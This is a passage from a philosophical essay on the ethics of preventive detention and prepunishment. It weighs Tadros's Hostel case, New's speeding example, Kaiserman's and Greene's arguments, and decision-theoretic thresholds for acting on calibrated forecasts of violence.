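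She finds a possible source of moral significance in the work of H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher who thought the law should interfere with people only after they choose to break it. If the law warns everyone that they will lose their protection from preventive detention if they stab someone, Owen had a fair chance to keep his. Martin has had no such chance, because he has obeyed every law and there was no rule he could have followed to avoid the forecast. This seems a better defence of forfeiture than the idea that Owen is the sort of man who deserves less respect.

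### Tadros and the hostel

Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, used to hold Duff's view and now rejects it. He distinguishes predicting that someone will do wrong from presuming it. An official predicts that Martin will kill just by forming that belief, and presumes it by treating Martin as a future killer when deciding what to do with him. Duff allows officials to predict wrongdoing but not to presume it.

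Tadros observes that nobody follows this rule with children. A father who expects his small son to hit the baby won't leave them alone together just to respect the boy's choice. Tadros asks what justifies treating adults differently. The obvious answer is that adults are responsible for what they do, and he tests it with a case he calls Hostel.

On a cold winter's night, a man called X asks for shelter at a hostel for vulnerable people, most of whom are black. X is well known to be racist and violent and to have little self-restraint. Jane, who decides whom to admit, has good reason to believe he may attack one of the residents, and it would be very hard to stop him. If she turns him away, the cold may well make him seriously ill.

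Tadros then imagines two versions of X, one a responsible agent and the other psychotic. He expects people to be at least as willing to shut out the responsible X as the psychotic one. He thinks this is because the responsible X could have avoided being a threat by making better judgements and learning some self-restraint. If being responsible gave someone a strong claim not to be treated according to a prediction, people should be more reluctant to shut out the responsible X.

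The first of Walen's three replies is that Jane has a special duty to the residents and no equal duty to X, whereas a state owes as much to the person it detains as to the people he threatens. But a duty to X would not oblige Jane to let him in. If the city ran the hostel and owed X a bed too, she could still reasonably keep him away from the residents, though she would have to find him a bed somewhere else.

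Walen next supposes that X has violent and racist opinions but, as far as anyone knows, has never acted on them. Walen doubts that Jane could then exclude him as easily as she could the psychotic X. This version is closer to Martin, who has never been violent, but it also makes X seem less dangerous, since most people with ugly opinions never attack anyone. A fairer test would change X's past and keep the danger high. Suppose a polite stranger with no record knocks on the door, and the forecaster gives a 95% chance that he will kill a resident that night. Few people would want Jane to let him sleep among the residents, though most would want her to find him a blanket and somewhere else to go. Walen's second reply therefore seems persuasive largely because the evidence of danger is weaker.

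Walen's third reply is that X may have forfeited the presumption through his earlier violence. Hostel would then not count against the presumption for people like Martin, who have forfeited nothing. This is the best of the three replies, because Tadros himself blames X for having become dangerous. But it fits awkwardly with Walen's own rule that people keep the presumption until a court convicts them. Jane knows X only by reputation. If that is enough for forfeiture, people can lose the presumption much more easily than Walen wants, but if a conviction is required, Jane may have to let X in.

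Hostel also differs from detention because Jane keeps X out of only one building, whereas detention would stop Martin from going anywhere outside his cell. The case therefore gives good support for locking Claire's front door, but much less for a month in custody.

### The case for acting on predictions

Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist, denies that prevention is a special kind of practice. According to Walen, he argues that much of the criminal law already aims to keep dangerous people from offending again, and that courts rely on probability when they convict. Juries never have certainty that the defendant did it. If a court could be as sure that someone will commit a crime as it must be to convict him of one, Schauer finds it "not entirely clear" that detaining him beforehand would be worse than punishing him afterward, and thinks it might sometimes be better. Every criminal court convicts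 some innocent people, and Schauer doesn't see why it is a greater wrong to deny people the chance to act against a prediction.

Schauer has a good case about errors. Wrongly convicting five people in a hundred is no better than wrongly detaining five in a hundred, and is probably worse, because a conviction also blames them. (Whether statistics about other people can ever be as good as evidence about the accused is a separate dispute.) His comparison is weaker for the 95 correct decisions, because a correct conviction punishes someone who has committed a crime, while a correct forecast leads to the detention of someone who, because of the detention, never commits one. Walen objects that Schauer ignores the choice that makes punishment deserved.

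Schauer can answer that preventive detention is not punishment, so nobody has to deserve it. Corrado's *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey* (1996) likewise holds that the rule against punishing people who have committed no crime is not by itself a reason to think preventive detention wrong. That seems right, so opponents have to argue from respect rather than desert.

In *The Difference Prevention Makes*, a reply to Schauer, the civil liberties lawyer David Cole warns that a preventive approach, particularly a coercive one, invites serious abuse. Governments have used minor charges as a pretext for detaining people they fear, and have expanded surveillance and the reach of terrorism law. These are strong reasons not to trust a real government with the power to detain Martin, but they are much weaker objections to a forecaster that is assumed to be benevolent.

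Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, has spent two decades defending detention based on dangerousness. Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, proposes that experts should decide how long to hold a convicted person, based mainly on his risk and within broad limits set by the legislature. The state would have to use the least drastic means that worked, offer treatment, and review each case regularly.

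He responds to the complaint that predictions are unreliable by arguing that judgements of blame are unreliable too. He cites a study in which people given clear instructions still had great difficulty telling whether an offender acted knowingly or recklessly, a distinction that can greatly change a sentence. He replies to the complaint that his scheme is undignified by arguing that the conviction has already held the offender accountable. The therapy that follows also teaches offenders that they are responsible for their actions and can change how they behave.

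Yet even Slobogin would not let the state detain Martin. He requires a crime, or conduct that is obviously about to lead to one, "even if the prediction is highly accurate", partly because officials could otherwise detain people on a whim. That worry is smaller with a calibrated machine. He also notes that people cannot help being young or male, and often cannot help being poor or unemployed. If such facts could lead to detention, even law-abiding people would feel pressure to avoid harmless situations that are associated with risk. A man might stay in a miserable marriage because separation would raise his risk score.

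A forecaster as accurate as Martin's would flag very few separated men, so most of them would have little reason to worry. But the few it did flag could be locked up even if they obeyed every rule, which is the situation Hart wanted the law to prevent.

Mayson would drop the requirement of an earlier act. In *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention*, she argues that the state may sometimes coerce people simply because doing so prevents more harm than it causes. Someone might object that locking Martin in a cell stops him from doing countless innocent things as well as from killing Claire. Mayson treats this as an objection about lost liberty, which is a harm the state can weigh, rather than about moral choice.

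Detaining a hundred men like Martin for a month would clearly prevent more harm than it caused. It would take away a little over eight years of liberty in total and prevent about 95 killings, assuming the men did not kill after their release instead. Mayson's approach would allow this if no gentler measure would protect the women.

Mayson also makes the more surprising claim that this approach may protect liberty and equality better than current doctrine does. Current doctrine strongly protects people who are neither accused, convicted nor ill, and gives everyone else much less protection. In *Dangerous Defendants*, she cites a study in which defendants rated high-risk by a risk tool had an 8.6% chance of being arrested again for a violent crime. Hardly anyone would jail an ordinary citizen over an 8.6% risk. If the same standard applied to everybody, voters who approved a power to detain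 would be subject to it themselves, so they would presumably want the standard to be demanding.

Honestly weighing the harm of jail against the harm of crime could also mean jailing far fewer people. Mayson and the economist Megan Stevenson asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. Most people thought even short stays in jail were so bad that only a very high risk of a serious crime could justify detaining someone. Stevenson and Mayson used their conclusion as the title of their article in The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*. Martin, at 95%, might be one of the very rare exceptions.

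The weakness of the approach is that whoever does the weighing can undervalue some people's liberty. The United States put a very low value on the liberty of people of Japanese descent when it interned them, and most voters had no reason to fear the same treatment. A common standard protects minorities only if the majority expects to be held to it too.

Tadros raises a different objection when discussing control orders, Britain's former restrictions on terrorism suspects. He suspects that the main argument for them ignores the "separateness of persons". Benefits to other people don't compensate one person for a loss, so a government can't justify ruining one life just by adding up small gains to many. This objection counts against detaining a thousand harmless people to make a city slightly safer, but much less against detaining Martin, because a month of his liberty is a smaller loss than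 Claire's life even when we compare only those two losses.

Douglas Husak, another philosopher of criminal law, takes a middle position. In *Lifting the Cloak* (2011), he accepts that existing systems of preventive detention flagrantly disregard principles of legality and desert, but he thinks a suitably modified system could be defended. He also thinks that people who object to preventive detention in principle will find it hard not to object to state punishment as well. In his essay for the Oxford collection, he suggests extending the criminal law to people with traits that predict danger, as long as those traits are under their control.

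Husak's condition gives people the fair chance that Hart wanted. A man who knows that he becomes violent when drunk and keeps drinking might meet the condition. Martin probably does not, because he didn't choose the separation and can only partly control how badly he takes rejection. Husak would relax the requirement of blame if the stakes were high enough, but it is unclear whether a single murder would be enough.

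### Which objections survive an accurate forecast

In an earlier article, *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, Slobogin collected four objections to preventive detention: it is unreliable, it is punishment in disguise, it violates the principle of legality, and it dehumanises people. He concluded that none justifies a complete ban. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would only partly answer the objection about unreliability. It would not exaggerate the danger from Martin, but the five false positives in every hundred would remain.

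Whether detention is punishment in disguise depends on how the state treats people in custody, not on how accurate its predictions are. Accurate prediction also doesn't remove the objection about legality if, as Slobogin says, people need to know what conduct could lead to the loss of their liberty. The charge of dehumanising people is harder to assess, because writers mean different things by it.

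In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas tries to identify what might make preventive detention disrespectful. Quarantine also confines people who don't deserve it in order to protect others, and few people call it disrespectful. The usual explanation is that a person can infect others without deciding to, as Mary Mallon could, but has to decide to commit a crime. On this view, detaining a potential criminal without trying to reason with him treats him like a dangerous animal. But a barrier down the middle of a motorway also restrains drivers without reasoning with them, and drivers don't generally find it insulting. The authorities can also combine detention with therapy that appeals to a person's reason.

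Douglas then asks whether the disrespect lies in what the authorities must think of the person they detain. They might overestimate how bad he is, or judge him without good evidence. Either mistake would be disrespectful, but an accurate forecaster would avoid both.

The view that it is disrespectful to act on any prediction of wrongdoing, even a correct one, rules out too much. Suppose very rich people evade tax more than others do, partly because they are less scrupulous about it, and the tax authority therefore checks them more closely. The authority is acting on a prediction of wrongdoing, but it is not obviously disrespecting them.

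A narrower version of the objection applies only to predictions based on things the person isn't responsible for, such as age or sex. It too holds even when the prediction is accurate, and it fits Martin's case fairly well, since the prediction is based on his temperament and on Claire's decision to leave. It would not apply to a man who had announced that he was going to kill her.

Douglas doubts that the severity of detention explains why it seems worse than a tax audit, because if the disrespect lies in what officials think of someone, it should not depend on how much they then do to him. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the wrong lies in officials' thoughts. Duff and Walen can answer that they are concerned with what Martin is entitled to, and he can be entitled not to spend a month in a cell without being entitled to avoid a tax audit.

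An objection that holds even when predictions are accurate must apply to the 95 men in a hundred who would have killed. Unlike the other five, they can't complain that they were harmless. They can complain only that nobody let them choose, which sounds weak from someone who would have chosen murder. Still, people can be wronged by being denied that choice, whatever they would have done. Similarly, police who search a house without a warrant wrong the owner even if they find stolen jewellery.

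The same example suggests that the complaint has limits. If someone inside the house were about to be killed, hardly anyone would want the police to wait for a warrant. Martin likewise has a real claim to make his own choice, but it is hard to see how that claim could outweigh Claire's life if detaining him were the only way to save her. Duff and Morse would have to say that it does, or that she can always be saved another way.

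Walen's test allows force only when the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. An ordinary police force may have no way to protect Claire except by acting early, but a machine that controls her front door can wait. Under this test, a machine that can do more at the last moment is permitted to do less to Martin weeks before.

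## Would the objection disappear if the prediction were certain?

In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New imagined a habitual speeder, Algy, who radios a traffic policeman, Ben, to say that he will break the speed limit on a remote Alaskan road at 10.31 the next morning. Both men know he will do it. Algy will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket today, but if Ben waits, Algy will leave the country and never pay. New thought Ben could rightly issue the ticket at once.

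He concluded that perhaps "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" stop us from punishing people before they commit a crime (quoted in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed*, 2025). On this view, the police wait for a crime only because they can't be sure it will happen.

The example is distracting because Algy agrees to the arrangement and because a fine he pays in advance looks rather like a fee for permission to speed. Alex Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* (2023) therefore makes Ben a sheriff who jails Algy for one night against his will. The next morning Algy goes free and speeds, as Ben knew he would, so the night in jail prevents nothing. Ben imposes it because he knows he will have no chance to punish Algy justly afterwards, perhaps because Algy is about to get diplomatic immunity.

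### The chance to stay innocent

One objection is that Ben punishes an innocent man. New replied that "innocent" can mean that a person never commits the crime, or only that he has not committed it yet. Everyone agrees that it is wrong to punish someone who never commits the crime, but Algy will commit his. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) explains that New compared punishment to paying for a television, which a customer can do before or after delivery. New also pointed out that courts convict people of past crimes without certainty, and he saw no reason to demand more than proof beyond reasonable doubt about future ones.

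Saul Smilansky answered in 1994 that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he can decide, even at the last minute, to keep to the limit. Smilansky thought punishing him beforehand fails to respect him as someone capable of that decision. New replied that if Ben knows Algy will not change his mind, waiting would be "no more than an empty gesture". According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), New also argued that Ben might show Algy more respect by taking him at his word than by assuming his resolve will fail. In *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality* (2011), Yaffe similarly finds it patronising to tell a determined person that he may feel differently later.

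Neither of New's replies fits Martin as described so far. If the probability that he will kill is 95%, five in every hundred men like him would not kill, so waiting is not an empty gesture. And no one can take Martin at his word, because he has announced nothing and, as far as anyone can tell, decided nothing.

If the forecast were certain, Smilansky would have to say that an opportunity deserves protection even when the person will not use it. That view is not absurd. Police who search a house without a warrant, for example, wrong the owner whatever they find. But if Ben jails Algy for the night, Algy is still as free as before to drive slowly in the morning, so Smilansky's complaint must be that Ben condemns him too early. Locking Martin in a cell to keep him away from Claire, by contrast, would take away his choice.

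### Is this a problem for compatibilists?

In *Determinism and prepunishment*, Smilansky turned the example against compatibilism. He assumes determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and also assumes that people can predict each other perfectly. A compatibilist thinks Algy will still speed freely and be to blame for it. Since everyone knows he will not change his mind, Smilansky concludes that the compatibilist has no principled objection to punishing Algy today. Most people find prepunishment abhorrent, so compatibilism would be a much more radical view than its defenders admit.

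Beebee replies that the problem comes from predictability and does not depend on determinism. Suppose libertarians about free will are right that earlier causes do not determine free choices, and that the police have reliable time travel. They visit next week, watch Smith commit a crime, then come back and arrest him. Nothing determined Smith's choice, yet waiting for him to change his mind is just as pointless as it would be if something had. Lake adds that some libertarians think a person's settled character determines many of their free actions, so these libertarians face the problem even without time travel.

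Beebee's reply succeeds in showing that Smilansky has found a puzzle about foreknowledge, which libertarians also have to solve. The reply doesn't establish that prepunishment is wrong, and Beebee doubts that common sense rejects it as firmly as Smilansky supposes.

Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, describes Stephen Kearns's objection that prepunishment might cause the crime, since an innocent person might commit it out of anger at being punished. Smilansky (2008), in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*, quotes Kearns's view that the practice is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody" and replies to it. Smilansky then restricted his argument to people who already intend the crime and will commit it whether or not anyone punishes them first. Kearns's objection does not apply to those cases, so it limits prepunishment without ruling it out.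 Kearns also doubted that even a perfect predictor would know what someone will do whether or not they are punished. Kaiserman thinks such knowledge is ordinary, since people know the sun will rise whether or not they eat a banana. But it is much harder to know how a person will react to a night in jail.

Michael Robinson argued in 2010 that compatibilists can agree with most people that punishment must be deserved and that nobody deserves it for a crime they have not committed. He also argued that punishing someone means treating him as having committed the crime, which is inappropriate if he has not. In one of his examples, a man called Jones will sell you his house next year and then refuse to leave. Even if earlier causes guarantee all this, you cannot throw Jones out today, because the house is still his.

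Shatsky answers that people can rightly treat a friend differently because she is going to die, although she is still alive. But the friend is already dying, so they are responding to her present condition, and the example seems to support Robinson. Lam (2016), in *On Smilansky's Defense of Prepunishment*, also takes Smilansky's side. Robinson's principles will not persuade New, who denies their assumption that people can deserve punishment only for what they have already done. They do answer Smilansky's claim that compatibilists have no principled objection to prepunishment, because compatibilists can consistently hold that only a past crime deserves punishment.

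In *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, Wringe (2012) gives a reason for the rule that Robinson relies on. On a communicative theory, punishment is a message of blame meant to make the offender feel remorse. Wringe argues that nobody can feel remorse for something they have not done. This holds whether or not determinism is true, so it is also a reply to Smilansky.

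Wringe's rule is weaker as a reply to New, because some future offenders could understand the message. Kaiserman imagines that Algy meets the victims of road accidents while in jail and comes to see that speeding is wrong. Algy also knows himself well enough to expect that he will be late one morning and speed anyway, and he is sincerely sorry about it. That is close enough to remorse to make the rule doubtful for Algy, though it still seems right for Martin. If a judge blamed Martin for murdering Claire when the idea had never entered his head, he would have no thought or act to recognise as his own.

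### Is anything wrong with prepunishment?

Kaiserman began his paper expecting to find out what was wrong with prepunishment, but concluded that nothing is wrong with it in principle. He considers six objections, which concern innocence, punishment that causes its own crime, deterrence, the duties that wrongdoers owe, reform, and whether anyone can know what a free person will do.

On innocence, Kaiserman argues that people can sometimes deserve things because of what they are going to do. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission may deserve honours before he leaves. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he never deserved them, which suggests that the honours were not just for volunteering. Kaiserman also cites the view that justice requires a person's suffering to match their wrongdoing over their whole life. On that view, it does not matter whether the suffering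 or the wrongdoing comes first.

Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, separates two ideas. One is that Algy already deserves his night in jail because of tomorrow's offence. The other is that he does not deserve it yet, so jailing him creates an injustice that his offence will later put right, just as delivering the goods settles a customer's advance payment. But a customer who has paid is entitled to the goods, and Lake objects that prepunishment would similarly seem to give Algy a licence to speed. Kaiserman denies this, because punishing someone after a crime does not make the crime permissible either.

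The objection about duties starts from a theory by the philosopher Victor Tadros, who devised the Hostel case. Tadros thinks the state may punish wrongdoers to deter others because their crimes leave them with a duty to bear some burden to protect people. Algy has no such duty yet. Kaiserman accepts that, but thinks others may sometimes impose the burden before the person has the duty. Suppose someone is about to punch you, and you can avoid the blow only by pulling a mafia enforcer in front of you. You know that the enforcer will be ordered tomorrow to punch you and will obey, though he doesn't yet intend to punch you. Kaiserman thinks you may use him as a shield. He compares this to contract law, which in many countries allows people to sue as soon as it is clear that the other side will break the agreement.

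The shield case is less obvious than he suggests. The enforcer has chosen a violent job and has presumably hurt people before, which makes it easier to accept that he gets hurt. If the shield were a shop assistant with a clean record who was going to punch you tomorrow for reasons she does not yet have, many people would hesitate to use her as one.

The most practical objection is that anyone able to prepunish a crime could usually prevent it. If Ben can jail Algy tonight, he could also keep him in jail tomorrow, and until he rules that out, he does not know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman replies that Algy might be so determined that Ben could stop him only by watching him around the clock or locking him up for life, which would be grossly excessive for a speeding offence. Once Ben has decided against that, he knows the offence will happen and can consider punishing Algy in advance.

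Two conditions remain. The authorities must know beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit the crime, which includes knowing that they cannot or will not prevent it. They must also know that they will not be able to punish the person justly afterwards. Kaiserman accepts that both conditions will rarely hold. They would hold even less often for murder, because no decent government would decide that saving Claire took too much effort. If the authorities can still protect her, Martin's case does not meet the first condition.

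### Deterrence and the MegaTech vault

Greene (2021) argues in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* that prepunishment could have terrible results. Many philosophers had assumed that it was a problem only for people who care whether punishment is deserved, and that anyone who judges punishment by its results could accept it.

Preston Greene imagines a company called MegaTech that lets employees into its vault every Friday to collect their own pay. On Monday, predictors work out who would steal on Friday if nobody intervened, and MegaTech fires those people. The company never punishes anyone afterwards, so an employee who is still there on Friday knows she won't be punished for stealing. She would therefore take extra money, and for that reason the predictors would have picked her out on Monday.

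The employee may have had no plan to steal, and an ordinary threat of dismissal would have kept her honest. Greene calls such people grudgingly compliant. A company that relied only on predictions would lose all of them along with its determined thieves, and a state that did the same would lock up everyone who obeys the law only for fear of punishment. Under both main theories of rational choice, it is rational for the employee to take the money once she is in the vault. Some rival theories imply otherwise, but a state could hardly count on its citizens to follow them.

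Greene then considers companies that use both methods:

| Chance of being caught before stealing | Chance of being caught after stealing | Total share punished | Risk the person was willing to take on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

In the last two rows the company punishes the same share of would-be thieves, but many employees might steal if they faced only a 10% risk, while few would at 80%. The company therefore punishes far fewer people in total in the 80% case. Greene suggests keeping punishment after the crime much more reliable than punishment before it. He also suggests allowing prepunishment only after someone has taken a substantial step, such as buying a gun, so that people can avoid it by not taking the step.

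Kaiserman partly answers the deterrence problem. Suppose that of every 100 people who commit murder, the police could convict 60 afterwards, 20 only beforehand, and 20 never. If the state punishes only afterwards, a man wondering whether to kill faces a 60% risk of punishment. If it also prepunishes the 20 it can convict only beforehand, the overall risk is 80%. On the point of killing, he knows that he has not been prepunished, so he is not one of those 20. The police can convict 60 of the remaining 80, so his risk is 75%, which is still higher than the 60% he would face without prepunishment.

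But the state could achieve the same 75% without jailing those 20 people early. It could send them letters saying that it knows they will kill and will be unable to punish them afterwards. Anyone who didn't get a letter would know he was not one of the 20. The letters would tell the 20 that they will go unpunished, but Kaiserman points out that there is no point in trying to deter people the authorities already know will kill. He concludes that prepunishment is not needed to deter people at the last moment. It could still discourage them earlier, because an 80% overall risk gives them more reason not to let a resentment grow, and gives parents and teachers more reason to steer children away from crime.

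His answer is partial because it assumes that the police keep punishing everyone they can catch afterwards. Greene's mass firing happens when a company stops doing that. Preventive detention carries the same danger. If a forecaster prevented every murder, a government might decide it no longer needed a law to punish murderers. Men who had been held back only by the fear of prison would then start to appear in the forecasts, and the state would have to detain them too. Keeping the law would reduce the number of people the state had to detain, even if nobody ever broke it.

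### Will kill, or would have killed

Ben knows that Algy will speed, but if the police detain Martin and Claire lives, they can never know that Martin will kill her, because he won't. They can know only that he would have killed her if they had left him alone. Greene (2022) makes this point in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* about Philip K. Dick's precogs, who do not see the future, since what they see never happens. He calls the supposed offence "counterfactual murder" and thinks the law sometimes treats attempted murder in the same way.

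A forecaster therefore has to predict two futures, one in which the state acts and one in which it does not. Tomlin suggests that prepunishment could be right only if the crime happens in both. For Martin there are four possible combinations:

| If the state leaves Martin alone | If it detains him for a month | What the month in custody achieves |
|---|---|---|
| He kills Claire | He kills her after his release | Nothing, though New might allow it as punishment |
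| He kills Claire | He never kills her | It saves her life, and there is no murder to punish |
| He never kills her | He kills her after his release | It causes the murder |
| He never kills her | He never kills her | It costs a harmless man a month of freedom |

Even if a forecaster is certain that Martin will kill Claire if he is left alone, that rules out only the last two rows. The forecaster could still be unsure about the second column, because detaining Martin might save Claire or merely delay her death.

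The case for punishing Martin fails if detention prevents the murder. Yaffe's Actuality Principle holds that a punishment for a crime is just only if the person actually commits that crime, and even New accepted this. Yaffe illustrates it with John McCain, who would have been president if he had won the 2008 election. Since he lost, it would have been delusional of him to take pride in having won. In the same way, Martin cannot feel guilty of a murder that he would have committed but did not.

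Yaffe uses the principle to explain why stopping the crime counts in favour of prevention but against prepunishment. If Ben jails Algy in advance for speeding, Algy comes to deserve the punishment only if he then speeds, so he never deserves it if the punishment stops him. A preventive measure, however, does not have to be deserved, and stopping the crime justifies it.

Daniel Statman disagrees about desert. As Tomlin explains, Statman thinks that someone who would commit murder in certain circumstances already deserves punishment for being that kind of person. This would make Martin punishable even if he never killed anyone, and would make other people punishable for what they would do in circumstances they will never meet. A great many people might kill under enough pressure, so Statman's view could make far too many people punishable.

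### What carries over to prevention

New's argument does not support locking Martin up, because New justified early punishment by the crime that follows it. If prevention works, there is no crime to punish, just as a customer has nothing to pay for if the television never arrives. Kaiserman's shield argument does not support it either, because if Martin never wrongs Claire, he never acquires a wrongdoer's duty to protect people. But he already has a simpler duty not to kill her, which detention would enforce.

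The objections from desert and remorse do not carry over either, as long as the detention really isn't punishment. Smilansky's objection, that a person should be left the chance to choose not to offend, does carry over. It is stronger against prevention than against prepunishment, because Algy can still make that choice after he leaves jail, while detention stops Martin from making it. But in New's case there was no victim for Ben to save. If Martin were certain to kill, the police could leave him that chance only by letting Claire die. Certainty would therefore make his claim to choose harder to defend, though it would not make him guilty of anything.

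### Is a foreseen choice still free?

Medieval philosophers, writing about God, discussed an old argument that foreknowledge destroys freedom. If someone knew on Monday that Martin would kill on Friday, nobody can change on Friday what that person knew on Monday, so Martin cannot refrain. The usual reply is that the forecast depends on what Martin will do, not the other way round. If he had been going to refrain, the forecaster would have predicted that instead.

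Kaiserman adds the philosopher David Lewis's point that saying someone can do something means it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which ones. Algy's driving slowly is incompatible with the fact that he will speed, but compatible with the facts about his car, his skill and the road. People usually have the latter facts in mind when they blame a driver who could have slowed down. Such foreknowledge is common in ordinary life. For example, people may know that an honest colleague could steal the petty cash but won't.

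This kind of knowledge does not require determinism. If Algy has sped along the same road every day for 20 years and regards speeding as part of who he is, Ben can know that he will speed tomorrow. Algy might still slow down, but that possibility is remote enough not to undermine Ben's knowledge. Some philosophers hold that there is no fact about what a free person will do until they do it. Kaiserman replies that if this is right, there is no future crime to punish, so the question of prepunishment does not arise.

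If the police stop Martin from killing, the old argument about foreknowledge and freedom does not apply to him, because nobody knew that he would kill. His detention, rather than the forecast, limits his freedom.

Beebee's time travellers could watch Smith commit his crime, but nobody can watch a killing that the police have prevented. A good enough forecaster could work out what Martin would have done if his character and circumstances settle it. But if libertarians are right that nothing settles a free choice until the person makes it, there may be no fact about what he would have chosen. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina believed that God knows what every free person would choose in any situation. In 1977 the philosopher Robert Adams objected that nothing could make a claim about such a choice true if the person never faces the choice and nothing determines it.

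On Adams's view, even an unlimited intelligence could say only that Martin would probably have killed Claire, so a libertarian who agrees with Adams can always reply that Martin might have refrained. Compatibilists don't have this reason to doubt that a forecast about Martin could be certain, and they would still hold him responsible if he chose to kill her.

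## How confident must the predictor be?

No real forecaster could be certain about Martin, so someone has to decide how probable the harm must be to justify acting on a forecast. One way to set that threshold is to weigh the harm of restraining a man who would have hurt nobody against the good of stopping a man who would have killed.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let D be the harm of restraining a harmless person, and B the good of stopping a real harm. If the probability that Martin will kill is p, restraining him has an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. On average it does more good than harm when

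p × B > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (B + D)

Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, credits an early version of this reasoning to John Kaplan, who applied it to criminal trials in 1967. Blackstone had written that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, D is 10, B is 1, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Other weights give very different thresholds:

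| Harm of restraining a harmless person (D) | Good of stopping a real harm (B) | Threshold | Harmless people restrained per harm stopped, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last row fits Martin best. It is reasonable to treat Claire's death as a thousand times worse than a month in custody, since a thousand months is about 83 years. On those weights, the state should detain Martin even if the predicted chance that he will kill her is 1% rather than 95%. It could also lock up a thousand recently separated men for a month to prevent one killing.

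The formula sets no minimum probability to protect the individual, because a large enough B can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. If the predicted crime would kill a thousand people instead of one, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

Gentler measures do not solve this problem. Suppose a guard outside Claire's building would cut the chance of her death from 95% to 1%. Many people would then want the state to leave Martin alone, but a 1% chance is still ten times the threshold, so under the formula the state should post the guard and detain Martin as well. Anyone who thinks the guard is enough must believe that Martin's liberty deserves some protection that the formula does not include.

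Kaplan's version counts only the harm done by mistakes, but correct decisions also do good and harm. Convicting a guilty person is usually thought good, and Jellema describes one plausible set of values under which counting that benefit lowers the threshold for conviction from 91% to 83%. For pretrial detention, by contrast, Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that the state must count a detainee's suffering in full, even if he really was dangerous, because American law forbids punishing people before trial. B is therefore the harm prevented minus the harm of detaining the person who would have caused it.

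That subtraction hardly matters for murder but matters a great deal for lesser crimes. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey comparing jail with crime, the median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. On those values, jailing a man for a month to stop one aggravated assault gains nothing even if the assault is certain, because B is zero and the threshold is 100%.

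The answer therefore depends heavily on the weights, and Jellema shows how hard they are to choose. He imagines a law that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. At first he assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10%. That seems far too low to him, so he revises the weights to make wrongful detention almost as bad as a missed crime, which gives about 52%. Jellema defends this back-and-forth as a way of making principles and judgements fit each other, and it does make the assumptions explicit. But he judged 10% too low before he chose the weights that were supposed to justify the higher threshold. The formula is more useful for revealing inconsistent values than for setting the threshold.

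### Being sure of a moderate risk

In 1978 the psychologist John Monahan and the lawyer David Wexler argued that a court can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that someone's risk is only moderate. "Beyond reasonable doubt" describes the court's confidence in its estimate of how likely harm is. In the same way, a person can be completely sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Many laws combine a required level of risk with a required level of confidence in that risk. In Kansas, a jury that commits a sexual offender after his sentence must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but only that he is likely to offend again. This is much weaker than the protection a defendant has at a criminal trial. Slobogin calls this sort of two-part standard a possible "sleight of hand", because a demanding phrase about confidence can hide a low requirement for risk. Vars (2012) asks whether a 1%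 chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness, and finds that the case law on sex offenders leaves this open. He used decision theory to calculate a minimum probability for commitment, choosing assumptions that favoured the government. Only one of the 20 American jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to it.

Lawyers also disagree about what a court must be confident of. Monahan and Wexler thought it should be confident about the facts that put a person in a risk group, such as his age, diagnosis and past crimes. Vars thinks the court should consider how precise the risk estimate is. For one tool he studied, a court could be 90% confident that a man's true risk was above 50% only if the tool estimated it at 65% or more.

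The precision of a forecast may not affect whether intervention is justified. Suppose one forecaster reads years of Martin's messages and puts the chance that he will harm Claire at 60%, and another gives the same figure after a short questionnaire. If both are calibrated, Claire is in equal danger in both cases, and the second estimate could be too high or too low. Requiring extra confidence gives Martin the benefit of that doubt and leaves Claire in danger. The better argument for precision is that a rough estimate is a reason to look for more evidence, since another hour's investigation might move the second forecast to 5% or 99%.

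Monahan and Wexler described a court that is sure about a moderate risk. A court using a real forecaster would probably be unsure about a very high risk instead, because killings are too rare to test a 95% forecast well.

### What calibration guarantees

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred men a 90% chance of harming someone and the state detains them all, about ten of them would not have harmed anyone. Calibration doesn't help identify those ten.

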